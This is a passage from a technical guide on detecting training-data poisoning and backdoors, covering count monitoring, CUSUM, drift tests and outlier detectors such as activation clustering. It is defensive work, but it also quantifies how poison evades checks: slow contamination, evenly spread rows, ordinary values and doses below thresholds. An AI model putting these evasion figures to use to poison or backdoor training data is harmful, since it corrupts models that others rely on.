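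- By duplicates. If a batch normally has 500 repeated rows with a standard deviation of 50, another 250 copies of an existing row are 5 standard deviations. The team has to count before the cleaning code removes duplicates, and an attacker can avoid the check by making every row slightly different.

Most sources' counts rise on busy days, which may account for much of the standard deviation of 20,000. Dividing each source's count by the day's total removes most of this shared variation. A source whose share has doubled then stands out even on a quiet day, when its raw count might look normal.

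Finer groups are more sensitive, but they contain fewer rows, and limits based on the normal distribution do not suit very small counts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a Motorola factory where samples contained an average of 1.88 broken wires of one kind. Setting the limit at three standard deviations above the average would give a false alarm about every 79 samples, compared with about every 741 for normally distributed data. Teams should set limits for such groups using a distribution meant for small counts, such as the Poisson, or combine counts from several days. Watching hundreds of groups also increases the number of false alarms.

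Ordinary faults can produce excesses just as large. If the small source loses its connection for two days and then sends three days of data at once, the batch has 200 extra rows, which is 20 standard deviations. An attacker who replaces 50 of the source's 100 rows, however, does not change the count.

### Choosing the baseline

All these figures depend on what the team treats as normal. The previous day is the easiest baseline, and TensorFlow's library similarly compares consecutive batches to check for changes in distribution. Comparing with the previous day reveals a sudden jump quickly, but if weekends are quiet, every Monday looks like a spike. Comparing Mondays with Mondays solves this, although a month then provides only four earlier values, too few for a reliable standard deviation.

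A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last 28 days, smooths out single odd days and adapts to real growth. A frozen baseline comes from a period the team has investigated and stays the same until somebody approves a new one. New data cannot alter a frozen baseline, but it becomes outdated as the business changes, so it produces more false alarms over time.

That advantage matters most against slow contamination, in which an attacker adds a little more each day. Suppose the small source normally sends 100 rows a day, and the attacker adds 1 row on the first day, 2 on the second, and 100 on the hundredth. On day 100, the source sends 200 rows. The previous seven days average 196, so the rolling comparison shows an excess of 4 rows, or 0.4 standard deviations, while a frozen baseline of 100 shows an excess of 100 rows, or 10 standard deviations.

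The difference appears well before then. The attacker's total passes 250 rows on day 22. With a limit of three standard deviations, the frozen baseline has roughly a 75% chance of having raised an alarm by that day, compared with about 14% for the seven-day average. The average is less likely to raise an alarm because it includes poisoned rows from previous days.

A longer window delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. Teams can reduce the problem by leaving flagged and quarantined data out of the rolling average, but this doesn't exclude slow contamination, because nothing flags it. Running both comparisons is safest. The rolling baseline finds sudden changes with few false alarms, and the frozen one shows how far the data has moved since somebody last examined it. When the frozen comparison raises an alarm, a person should find out why the source has grown before approving a new baseline,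 because automatically replacing the frozen set every month would turn it into a rolling one.

Any baseline also needs enough data. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* considers a common factory procedure that estimates the standard deviation from 25 small groups of measurements. The estimate is too low about half the time, and in 10% of cases it is less than 90% of the true value. A low estimate makes the control chart's limits too narrow, which causes extra false alarms. In one example based on 100 measurements, widening a chart's limits by about 15% gives 90% confidence that false alarms will be no more frequent than intended.

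### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A frozen baseline makes a slow change visible, but a rule that judges each day separately can still miss it. If a source sends slightly too many rows on 20 days out of 30, every day may stay within the limit. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. It is an established quality-control method with its own international standard, which iTeh's *Control charts* describes as covering both measurements and counts.

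The test first converts each day's count into a standardised excess, z, by subtracting the normal average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then updates a running sum, S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The test subtracts a small allowance, k, every day so that ordinary variation does not build up. It raises an alarm when the sum, S, exceeds a limit, h. If S would fall below zero, the test resets it to zero. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, explains that this reset speeds up detection because a long run of low values can't offset a later rise.

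For the small source, which averages 100 rows a day with a standard deviation of 10, an allowance of 0.25 standard deviations is 2.5 rows and a limit of 8 standard deviations is 80 rows. Each day, the test adds the count minus 102.5 to a running sum. If the source sends 104, 109, 98, 107 and 112 rows on five days, the sum goes from 1.5 to 8, down to 3.5, back to 8 and up to 17.5. None of these counts is unusual on its own, but the sum will reach the limit of 80 if the pattern continues.

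The allowance determines which changes the test finds fastest. The standard choice is half the shift the team wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). With that allowance, the test has the shortest average delay for a shift of that size among all tests with the same rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.25 suits a lasting rise of half a standard deviation, or 5 extra rows a day in the small source.

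The average time to an alarm follows from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Maghsoodloo gives as

average days to alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ is the shift minus the allowance, both in standard deviations, and b is the limit plus 1.166. With a limit of 8, b is 9.166. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives about 738 days between false alarms. After a lasting rise of half a standard deviation, Δ is +0.25 and the average delay is about 29 days.

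By comparison, a one-sided three-sigma rule raises an alarm on any day when the count is more than three standard deviations above the original average. Before the rise, the chance of this is 0.135% a day, so a false alarm occurs about every 741 days, almost the same rate as with CUSUM. After the rise, a count needs to be only 2.5 standard deviations above the new average to raise an alarm, so the daily chance grows to 0.62%. The average delay is then about 161 days, more than five times as long as with CUSUM. These figures assume that the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, and that the team knows their true average and standard deviation.

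The same formulas show how many poisoned rows would get in before an alarm at different speeds, if the small source's baseline stays frozen.

| Extra rows a day | Shift in standard deviations | Days to CUSUM alarm | Poisoned rows by then | Days to three-sigma alarm | Poisoned rows by then |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 264 | 264 | 536 | 536 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 29 | 144 | 161 | 805 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 113 | 44 | 440 |
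| 30 | 3 | 3.3 | 98 | 2 | 60 |

At 5 rows a day, an attacker needs 50 days to add 250 rows. On average, CUSUM raises an alarm three weeks before that, while the three-sigma rule has only a 27% chance of firing in those 50 days. At 1 row a day, the attacker finishes after 250 days, shortly before the CUSUM alarm, which takes 264 days on average. An alarm that late is also hard to tell from the false ones, which occur about every two years in each source. CUSUM makes slow poisoning slower or harder, but it can't rule it out.

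The last line of the table shows why a team should run both tests. A large, sudden excess crosses the three-sigma limit before the sum reaches its own limit. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* finds the same pattern with somewhat different settings and notes that factories often use both charts together. Running both roughly doubles the false alarms unless the team raises the limits.

The chapter also describes the exponentially weighted moving average, a compromise that gives recent days the most weight. With 20% of the weight on the latest measurement, it detects a shift of half a standard deviation in about 40 days, compared with 38 for CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms. With 40%, it detects large shifts sooner but takes 58 days to detect this small one, even though false alarms become more frequent.

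Irregular counts weaken both CUSUM and the simpler rule. If the small source has a standard deviation of 30, the same 5 extra rows a day are only a sixth of a standard deviation. The average delay rises from 29 days to about 150, and the attacker adds about 750 rows in that time.

A rolling baseline does even more damage. Suppose the team keeps the allowance of 0.25 and the limit of 8 but recalculates the average from the last 28 days. When the count rises by half a standard deviation, the average starts to rise too, and after 14 days the count exceeds it by no more than the allowance. By then, the shift has added less than 2 to the sum, which must reach 8 to trigger an alert. CUSUM therefore needs a baseline that stays fixed while the sum accumulates.

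After an alarm, the team has to search backwards, because poisoned rows have already been entering the training data for weeks. The number of days since the sum was last at zero gives a rough starting point. In a simulated example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average was about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the eighth measurement on. CUSUM raised an alarm at the twelfth, while a three-sigma chart raised none in all 15. But the sum had last been at zero at the first measurement, so a team that quarantined everything after that would have included six good measurements along with all the bad ones.

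If the investigation clears the source, the team can restart the sum at half the limit instead of zero, which the chapter calls a head start. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 measurements to 430. A head start is useful when a supplier has just fixed a fault, because the repair may not have worked.

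Real counts often break the assumption of independence. A marketing campaign can keep a source above its average for two weeks, and the sum will rise just as it would during an attack. Correcting for weekdays and known events removes some of these false alarms. For small groups, the chapter recommends a version of CUSUM that adds up the counts themselves. With a normal average of 4 rows, it detects a rise to 6 in about 10 samples, compared with 23 for a three-sigma limit, and gives slightly fewer false alarms. A team can estimate its false alarm rate better by replaying several months of its own clean data and counting how often the test fires than by relying on the formula's figure of 738 days.

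## Testing for drift between batches

An attacker who replaces rows leaves the counts unchanged but may change the values. Drift tests check for such changes by comparing how often values occur in the new batch and in the baseline. Each test measures the size of the difference, and many also give a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed.

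### Inputs, labels and the relation between them

A labelled batch, with inputs x and labels y, can drift in three ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, for example when a source starts serving a new country. In label shift, the label frequencies, p(y), change, as when the share of purchases labelled fraudulent rises from 1% to 2%. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes, so that purchases people used to label honest are now labelled fraudulent.

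Much of the research on drift concerns finished models, which receive inputs without labels, so it concentrates on changes in the inputs. In a training pipeline, once the labels have arrived, the team can also test for changes in the labels and in the relation between inputs and labels before any model trains on the batch. Flipped labels and backdoors mainly affect that relation, so the test has to treat the label as one more field and compare combinations of values between batches.

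Such a test can show that the labelling has changed, but somebody has to relabel a sample to find out which labels are right. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) describes a way to reduce this work by combining a few true labels with a model's predictions in a test that accumulates evidence over time. When the researchers gradually poisoned the labels in a data stream, the combined test detected the change much sooner than a test that used only the true labels. Neither test raised a false alarm on the clean stream.

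### Comparing one field at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic suits numbers. Let F(x) be the share of rows with a value of at most x. The statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If 40% of purchases were under $20 last week and 45% are today, D is at least 0.05. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring ships, gives a standard formula for the p-value. For large samples of n and m rows, it puts the 5% threshold at

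D ≈ 1.358 · √(1/n + 1/m).

The population stability index (PSI) compares shares in categories, or in bins when the field is a number. A common choice is ten bins that each hold a tenth of the baseline, called deciles. If pᵢ is the old share in bin i and qᵢ the new one, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

An empty bin would require the logarithm of zero, so *Harbormaster* replaces any empty share with one in a million. PSI comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces PSI's name and usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring. A value below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a substantial change.

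Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ).

Because of this averaging, the result stays finite even when a bin is empty, and it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). NannyML's guide to its monitoring library, *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, explains that some tools report the square root of this result, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

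The largest category difference, or L-infinity distance, is max |qᵢ − pᵢ|. If one of two labels rises from 10% of rows to 12%, the largest difference is 0.02, the PSI is 0.004, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0005 and its square root is 0.023. Each measure therefore needs its own threshold. TensorFlow uses the largest difference for categorical data and an approximate Jensen-Shannon divergence for numeric data, and TensorFlow's guidance is to find thresholds by experiment.

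Wasserstein distance adds up the whole gap between the two cumulative curves instead of taking its highest point:

W = ∫ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)| dx.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance values would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one, measured in the field's own units, such as dollars.

For categorical data, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed count O in each category with the count E expected if nothing had changed, and sums (O − E)²/E over all categories. Dividing by the expected count makes the test sensitive to growth in rare categories.

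### Comparing several fields at once

Drift tests for text and images usually use embeddings, the internal representations that a trained network produces. Testing each number in an embedding separately can miss changes in how the numbers relate to each other, so teams also use tests that compare whole embeddings.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for distant ones. Its square is

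MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new).

If both samples come from the same distribution, rows resemble the other sample as much as their own, and the statistic is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only when the distributions are identical. To obtain a p-value, the software repeatedly shuffles the rows between the two samples and recalculates the statistic. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 shuffles. If 2 of 100 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is roughly 2%. The exact calculation compares every pair of rows, so two samples of a million rows each need about a trillion comparisons between the samples, plus those within each sample. Large pipelines therefore use a subsample or an approximation.

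*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a simple test (KS) to the scores a classifier assigns to texts and a joint test (MMD) to the embeddings, because the embeddings can change even when the distribution of scores does not.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. The team uses half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should get about 50% of the test rows right, so significantly higher accuracy indicates drift. An analyst can then start by looking at the rows that the classifier most confidently calls new.

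| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KS | Numbers | Insensitive to changes in the tails |
| PSI | Categories and binned numbers | Customary thresholds ignore sample size |
| Jensen-Shannon | Numbers and categories | Barely separates strong from extreme shifts |
| Largest difference | Fields with many categories | Misses many small changes |
| Chi-squared | Categories | Flags harmless changes in large samples |
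| Wasserstein | Numbers whose units matter | A few extreme values can dominate |
| MMD | Embeddings and joint changes | Slow, and depends on the kernel |
| Old-or-new classifier | Mixed fields and joint changes | Needs many rows |

Several of the entries for single fields follow NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*.

Joint tests matter because poisoning can leave the distribution of each field unchanged. Suppose 1,000 rows have two yes/no fields, with 250 rows in each of the four combinations. After poisoning, 300 rows have "yes" in both fields, 300 have "no" in both, and 200 have each mixed combination. Each field still has 500 of each answer, so KS, PSI and the rest detect no change when applied to one field at a time, even though the correlation between the fields has risen from 0 to 0.2.

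Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, prove that such changes preserve the totals and test the effect on two image generators trained on photographs of faces and food. The generators learned the false associations, but the frequencies of the chosen features and the measured image quality stayed about the same. Detecting the attack would require knowing the normal frequency of every pair of features, which the researchers consider infeasible in practice. That is fair for images, where an attacker can choose features nobody has listed. A table with 50 fields, however, has only 1,225 pairs to check, or 49 if the check covers only pairs that include the label.

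### How far a small dose can move a distribution

All these methods have trouble with small doses, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the clean rows of a new batch have the same distribution as the baseline, and a fraction e of the batch is poisoned. The new cumulative share at any value x is then

F_new(x) = (1 − e) · F_old(x) + e · F_poison(x),

and subtracting the old share leaves

F_new(x) − F_old(x) = e · (F_poison(x) − F_old(x)).

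Both shares in the bracket lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. Poison can therefore move the cumulative distribution by at most e, whatever values the attacker chooses.

In the running example, 250 of 1,000,000 rows are poisoned, so the poisoned fraction e is 0.00025. The 5% KS threshold for two samples of 1,000,000 rows is about 0.0019, almost eight times e. Random variation can still push the statistic over the threshold, but it does so on about 5% of clean days too.

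Reaching the threshold at this dose would take about 59 million rows in each sample, with nearly 15,000 poisoned rows among them. Even with an unlimited baseline, the team would need a batch of 29.5 million rows. These figures assume the best case for the defender, in which every poisoned value lies beyond all the clean ones, where a range check would probably catch it. If the poisoned values sit at the median of the clean data, they move the distribution by only half of e, and the team needs about 236 million rows in each sample.

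PSI with its customary thresholds is much less sensitive still. Suppose all the poison falls in one decile. That bin's share rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9e, each of the other nine shrinks to 0.1(1 − e), and the formula becomes

PSI = 0.9e · ln((1 + 9e) / (1 − e)).

| Share of the batch that is poisoned | PSI |
|---:|---:|
| 0.025% | 0.0000006 |
| 3% | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.019 |
| 12.5% | 0.10 |
| 21% | 0.25 |

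If the poisoned rows all fall in one decile and make up a small fraction e of the batch, the population stability index (PSI) is roughly 9e², so halving the fraction cuts PSI to a quarter. An attacker could put 30,000 poisoned rows into one decile of a million-row batch, and PSI would be only 0.007. *Harbormaster* reports drift when PSI reaches 0.25, or when it reaches 0.1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is also significant. This rule prevents some false alarms in small samples, but it cannot detect poison concentrated in one decile if the poison makes up less than about 12.5% of the batch.

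*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 don't correspond to any particular false alarm rate. A team can instead set a threshold based on sample size. With ten bins and two samples of a million rows, a PSI of about 0.000034 is significant at the 5% level. Poison in one decile reaches that PSI at a dose of roughly 0.19%, or 1,900 rows. That is far fewer than 125,000 rows, but still far more than 250.

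Default settings can be even looser. For category fields, Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* sets the default threshold at 0.3 for the largest difference in any category's share. Poison can't change a category's share by more than the poisoned fraction of the batch, so an attacker would have to control at least 30% of the batch to trigger this alarm.

The same limit applies to joint tests, because the share of rows with any combination of values changes by at most e. With samples of equal size, even an ideal classifier telling the batches apart can exceed 50% accuracy by only e/2, or 0.0125 percentage points in the running example, while chance alone typically moves its accuracy on a million test rows by 0.05 points. With the usual kernels, MMD² is at most 2e², so it also shrinks with the square of the dose.

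Drift tests are more likely to catch 250 poisoned rows in a million-row batch if the rows share a rare category or contain extreme values. If all 250 rows carry a country code that normally appears in 100 rows, a chi-squared test comparing the batch with an equally large baseline gives a statistic of about 139, well above the 5% threshold of 55 for a field with 40 codes. PSI and the largest difference stay far below their usual thresholds because the code's share rises by only 0.00025. Wasserstein distance can respond to extreme values. If purchases average $50 with a standard deviation of $100, then 250 rows of $10,000 raise the average by about $2.50, more than 17 times its usual variation between million-row batches. An attacker who uses common categories and ordinary amounts can avoid detection by both tests.

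### Larger samples and smaller groups

Collecting more rows makes a test more sensitive to every change, including harmless ones. If 40% of purchases are under $20 on Monday and 40.5% on Tuesday, the gap of 0.5 percentage points is more than twice the threshold for two samples of a million rows each. A team that gathered 59 million rows to detect the poison in the running example would also get alarms from harmless changes of 0.025 percentage points. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, found that false drift alerts at a large technology company often came from expected patterns, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

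Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any category has changed by more than a tolerance the team has chosen, instead of whether it has changed at all. This makes sense for a bank deciding whether to rebuild a credit model, but it can miss poisoning. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, up to 5,000 poisoned rows in a batch of a million stay within the limit wherever the attacker puts them.

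Testing smaller groups works better because the number of poisoned rows needed to reach the detection threshold grows with group size, though more slowly. With two samples of n rows each, poison can reach the 5% KS threshold only if at least 1.92 · √n rows are poisoned.

| Rows in each sample | 5% KS threshold | Poisoned rows needed in the best case |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 61 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 136 |
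| 17,000 | 0.015 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1,921 |
| 59,000,000 | 0.00025 | 14,750 |

If all 250 poisoned rows come through one source of 5,000 rows, they can shift its distribution by up to 0.05, nearly twice the threshold. Testing 200 sources at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms a day for each field. Dividing the 5% by 200 to correct for this raises the threshold only to 0.042, so the test can still detect the poisoning. PSI for the same shift is only 0.019, so a team that keeps the customary PSI threshold gains nothing from testing each source.

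Grouping by label helps when the poisoned rows share a rare label. If 20,000 rows normally have that label, 250 poisoned ones make up about 1.2% of the group, slightly below the KS threshold of 1.4%. Testing that label within each source would make the poisoned rows much easier to detect. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) applies the KS test within each class, with fewer than 1,000 samples per class per day. Like row counts, these tests don't help if the attacker spreads the rows evenly.

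### Failing Loudly and its successors

The best-known comparison of drift tests is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The researchers used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating or shifting them, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and each test ran on between 10 and 10,000 examples. They repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

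The researchers also compared ways of simplifying the images before testing them. The best method ran an ordinary image classifier and applied a KS test to each of its output probabilities, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 examples and 79% with 10,000. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. A classifier trained to separate old from new images detected only 21% with 100 examples but 67% with 10,000. A team that retrains every day could use the best method with little extra computation, because yesterday's model can supply the probabilities.

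Detection was worse when fewer images had changed. With 10,000 examples, the best method detected 85% of shifts that affected half the images and 66% of those that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. The smallest share the study tested, 10%, is 400 times the dose in the running example. The researchers also state that their approach does not defend against worst-case attacks, since an attacker could change the images without changing their simplified versions.

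The tests also flagged a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not hurt the classifier's accuracy.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced part of this work and extended it to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. It first tested artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. Several common tests applied to individual input fields, including PSI and chi-squared, missed the change in four of the five families of streams. In the fifth, these tests responded to a fault in the program that generated the data. MMD and other tests that compared whole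 rows, including the label, detected the change in every family.

The Trendyol experiment used invented labels, some of which the researchers then changed. They divided the table into 50 parts of about 2.75 million rows each and compared each part with a fixed baseline of up to 100,000 rows. In the strong version, between 5.2% and 10.3% of all labels changed. A fast approximation of MMD flagged 80.4% of the affected parts and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. But the changed labels were concentrated in some parts of the table. The paper's formulas imply that about 26% of the labels changed in a fully affected part, so the 80% detection rate is for a very large share of changed labels.

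In the weak version, between 0.29% and 0.57% of all labels changed, and no test could reliably separate affected parts from unaffected ones. By the same formulas, a fully affected part had about 1.4% changed labels, or some 39,000 rows. This is consistent with the dose limit, but it comes from one run of each scenario and may partly reflect the choice of thresholds. The changes also made one label more frequent, a clue that equal flips in both directions would not provide.

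Pullu and colleagues' KS test flagged every part of the table, affected or not. They took the baseline from the table's first rows instead of sampling at random, so columns that resembled row numbers always looked different. A team should leave such columns out of drift tests and draw both the baseline and the comparison sample at random.

Small batches can cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 fields. With no real drift, PSI with a threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 rows a day, on 12 days at 150 rows and on fewer than 2 at 200. Singh recommends KS as the default for small and moderate batches, partly because it raised an alarm on less than one clean day in 30. That figure is doubtful, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about half of all clean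 days, and Singh's tables show the same KS counts with and without a correction for multiple tests. The PSI result is more believable, because 50 rows split across ten bins leaves about five rows in each, and counts that small vary a great deal by chance.

### Tests with deliberate poison

None of these comparisons used data designed to corrupt a model during training, and the few studies that have used such data give less encouraging results. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the data used to train world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Before training, a defender used a clean reference model to predict each recorded step and added up the prediction errors with CUSUM. On the simulated task MW-Push, this flagged 40% of crudely poisoned recordings, with a false-positive rate of 6%. When the attacker prioritized keeping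 the poisoned data close to normal data, detection was little better than chance. The researchers note that a different sequential test might do better.

*Online AutoML* (2026) flipped labels and added noise in data from networks of connected devices, at poisoning rates of 0%, 40% and 100%. It used EDDM, a drift detector that monitors how closely a classifier's mistakes follow one another. The number of alarms varied greatly with the classifier, the kind of poison and the rate, so EDDM gave no dependable measure of poisoning even at rates more than a thousand times that of the running example. EDDM also needs a working model and labels to check the model's predictions against.

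No distribution test is guaranteed to detect every effective attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* notes that the inputs on which a poisoned model misbehaves may have zero probability under both the clean and the poisoned distribution. The two distributions could then be identical even though the attack works.

A careless response to drift can help an attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware classifiers that are kept up to date by labelling the most unusual new programs and adding them to the training data. The poisoned examples are harmless programs with correct labels, and the attacker benefits when the drift detector flags them as unusual, because flagged programs are added to the training set. Some attacks that fooled the classifier worked less well against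 the drift detector. Even so, a team that retrains on flagged examples should check where they came from as well as whether their labels are right.

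## Scoring individual examples as outliers

Outlier detectors score each example separately, so clean data doesn't dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples as it does in drift tests. The pipeline can flag every example that scores above a threshold, or the highest-scoring few percent of each class. Detectors differ in how they define an outlier and in whether they can score an example before a model has trained on it.

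### Scores for tables and simple features

Most of these scores are distances, so the team first has to put the fields on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. Otherwise a purchase amount in dollars could outweigh all the other fields together.

The simplest score is the distance between a row and the average row with the same label. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write it as

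s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖,

where x is the row's list of features and μ_y is the average for its label y. This is cheap to compute, but it loses power as the number of fields grows. With 50 independent, normally distributed fields on a common scale, the squared distance of a clean row averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A row that is 6 standard deviations off in one field averages 86, which stands out. With 500 fields, clean rows average 500 with a standard deviation of 32, and the same odd row averages only 536.

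One remedy is to measure distance only in a relevant direction, such as the line between the averages of the two classes, which Koh and colleagues' "slab" score uses. A row with a flipped label has the features of one class and the label of the other, so along that line it lies far from the average of the class it is labeled as. Poisoned rows also pull the averages towards themselves, so it is safer to compute them from the trusted baseline than from the new batch.

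A class can contain several natural groups, such as small household purchases and large business ones, and its average may then fall in the empty space between them. Distance to near neighbours works better for such classes than distance to the average. Koh and colleagues score each row by its distance to the fifth-nearest row. A row with five close neighbours gets a low score, even if those neighbours are all poisoned too. Measuring distance to trusted baseline rows instead avoids this weakness, but it also flags new, harmless kinds of customer.

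Fields often depend on each other. If a table lists a price, a tax and a total, clean rows fill only a flat plane within the three-dimensional space, because the total equals the sum of the other two. A row with a price of $100, a tax of $20 and a total of $150 lies off that plane, although each value is ordinary. The subspace score generalises this. It finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and measures how much of each row they leave unexplained:

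s(x) = ‖(I − BBᵀ)x‖,

where the columns of B are those directions. Koh and colleagues keep just enough directions to leave 5% of the squared variation unexplained.

An isolation forest scores rows without measuring distances. The software takes a small random sample of rows, splits it at a random value of a random field, and repeats this within each part until every row is alone. In a sample of 256 rows, a row with a $9,000 refund might be alone after three cuts, while a typical row takes about ten. Each full set of cuts forms a tree, and a row's score comes from its average number of cuts over perhaps 100 trees. Each cut uses a single field, so the method responds weakly to rows whose values are unusual only in combination, like the one with the wrong total.

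A classifier's loss on an example can also serve as an outlier score. The loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the recorded label. A label assigned 90% probability has a loss of 0.1, and one assigned 1% has a loss of 4.6, so a high loss suggests that the label is wrong. In Koh and colleagues' version, the classifier trains on all the suspect data, so it can fit the poisoned rows and lower their loss. A team that retrains every day can avoid this by scoring today's rows with yesterday's model, provided yesterday's data was clean.

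A detector can also compare an example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. If a purchase is labelled "fraudulent" but nine of the ten trusted rows nearest to it are labelled "honest", the detector flags it. For images, the detector has to find neighbours using a network's internal representation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a neighbour-based defence against two clean-label attacks. These attacks move an image's representation close to those of images from another class, so its neighbours' labels differ from its own.

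RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", measures how much an example harms the model instead of how unusual the example is. The team trains one model on trusted data and another on the same data plus the candidate example, then compares their accuracy on a trusted test set. If the second model is worse by more than a set margin, the team rejects the example. This takes about as many training runs as there are examples, so at one second per run, a daily batch of a million rows would take over 11 days. Testing the data from each of 200 sources as a whole would take only about 200 runs, but rejecting a source would discard its good rows along with the bad ones.

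In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) consider methods like RONI infeasible for deep networks. They also point out the more basic problem that a backdoor does not lower accuracy on ordinary test data, and the team has no test examples with the trigger. RONI is therefore suited to detecting poison that lowers general accuracy, but it cannot detect a backdoor.

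### Scores from a network trained on the suspect data

Chen and colleagues' own method, activation clustering, relies on the fact that a network can reach the same label from different features. The network classifies a clean picture of a speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. If a poisoned stop sign carries the same label, the network reaches that label through the features of stop signs plus the trigger. The two pictures should therefore produce different activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.

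The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Separate the examples by label and reduce each set of activations to a few dimensions.
4. Split each set into two clusters with k-means, which puts every example in the cluster whose centre is nearer.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

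The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues offer three tests. The first compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a small cluster of its own. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data; in their experiments, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 was reasonable. The third, which takes the most computation, retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses the new network to classify that cluster's examples. If more of them go to some other class than to their recorded label, the cluster is probably poison. A person can confirm the result by viewing a mosaic of the cluster's images.

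Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced in the same month, look for a direction instead of a cluster. After training a network, the software takes the representations of all examples with one label and subtracts their average. It then finds v, the direction in which they vary most, and scores each example by

τ = ((r − r̄) · v)²,

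where r is the example's representation and r̄ the average. If the poisoned examples all lie off to one side, they stretch the data in that direction and get high scores. The team guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many from every class, and trains again.

The same calculation failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so reliably. This also suggests that an earlier clean model would work poorly here, since it has not learned the new trigger.

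Spectral signatures can fail if the variation that poison adds in one direction is smaller than the natural variation of clean examples in another. SPECTRE, a later method, tries to correct for this. It estimates the average and spread of the clean data with statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot shift much, then rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. Any direction with unusually high variance after rescaling is suspicious.

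| Method | What it needs | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Class average, neighbour distance, subspace, isolation forest | A trusted baseline | Before training |
| Training loss | A trained classifier | Before training, with an earlier model |
| Neighbours' labels | Labels; for images, an earlier network | Before training, once labels arrive |
| RONI | A trusted test set and many trial models | After the trial runs |
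| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | A network trained on the suspect data | After a full training run |

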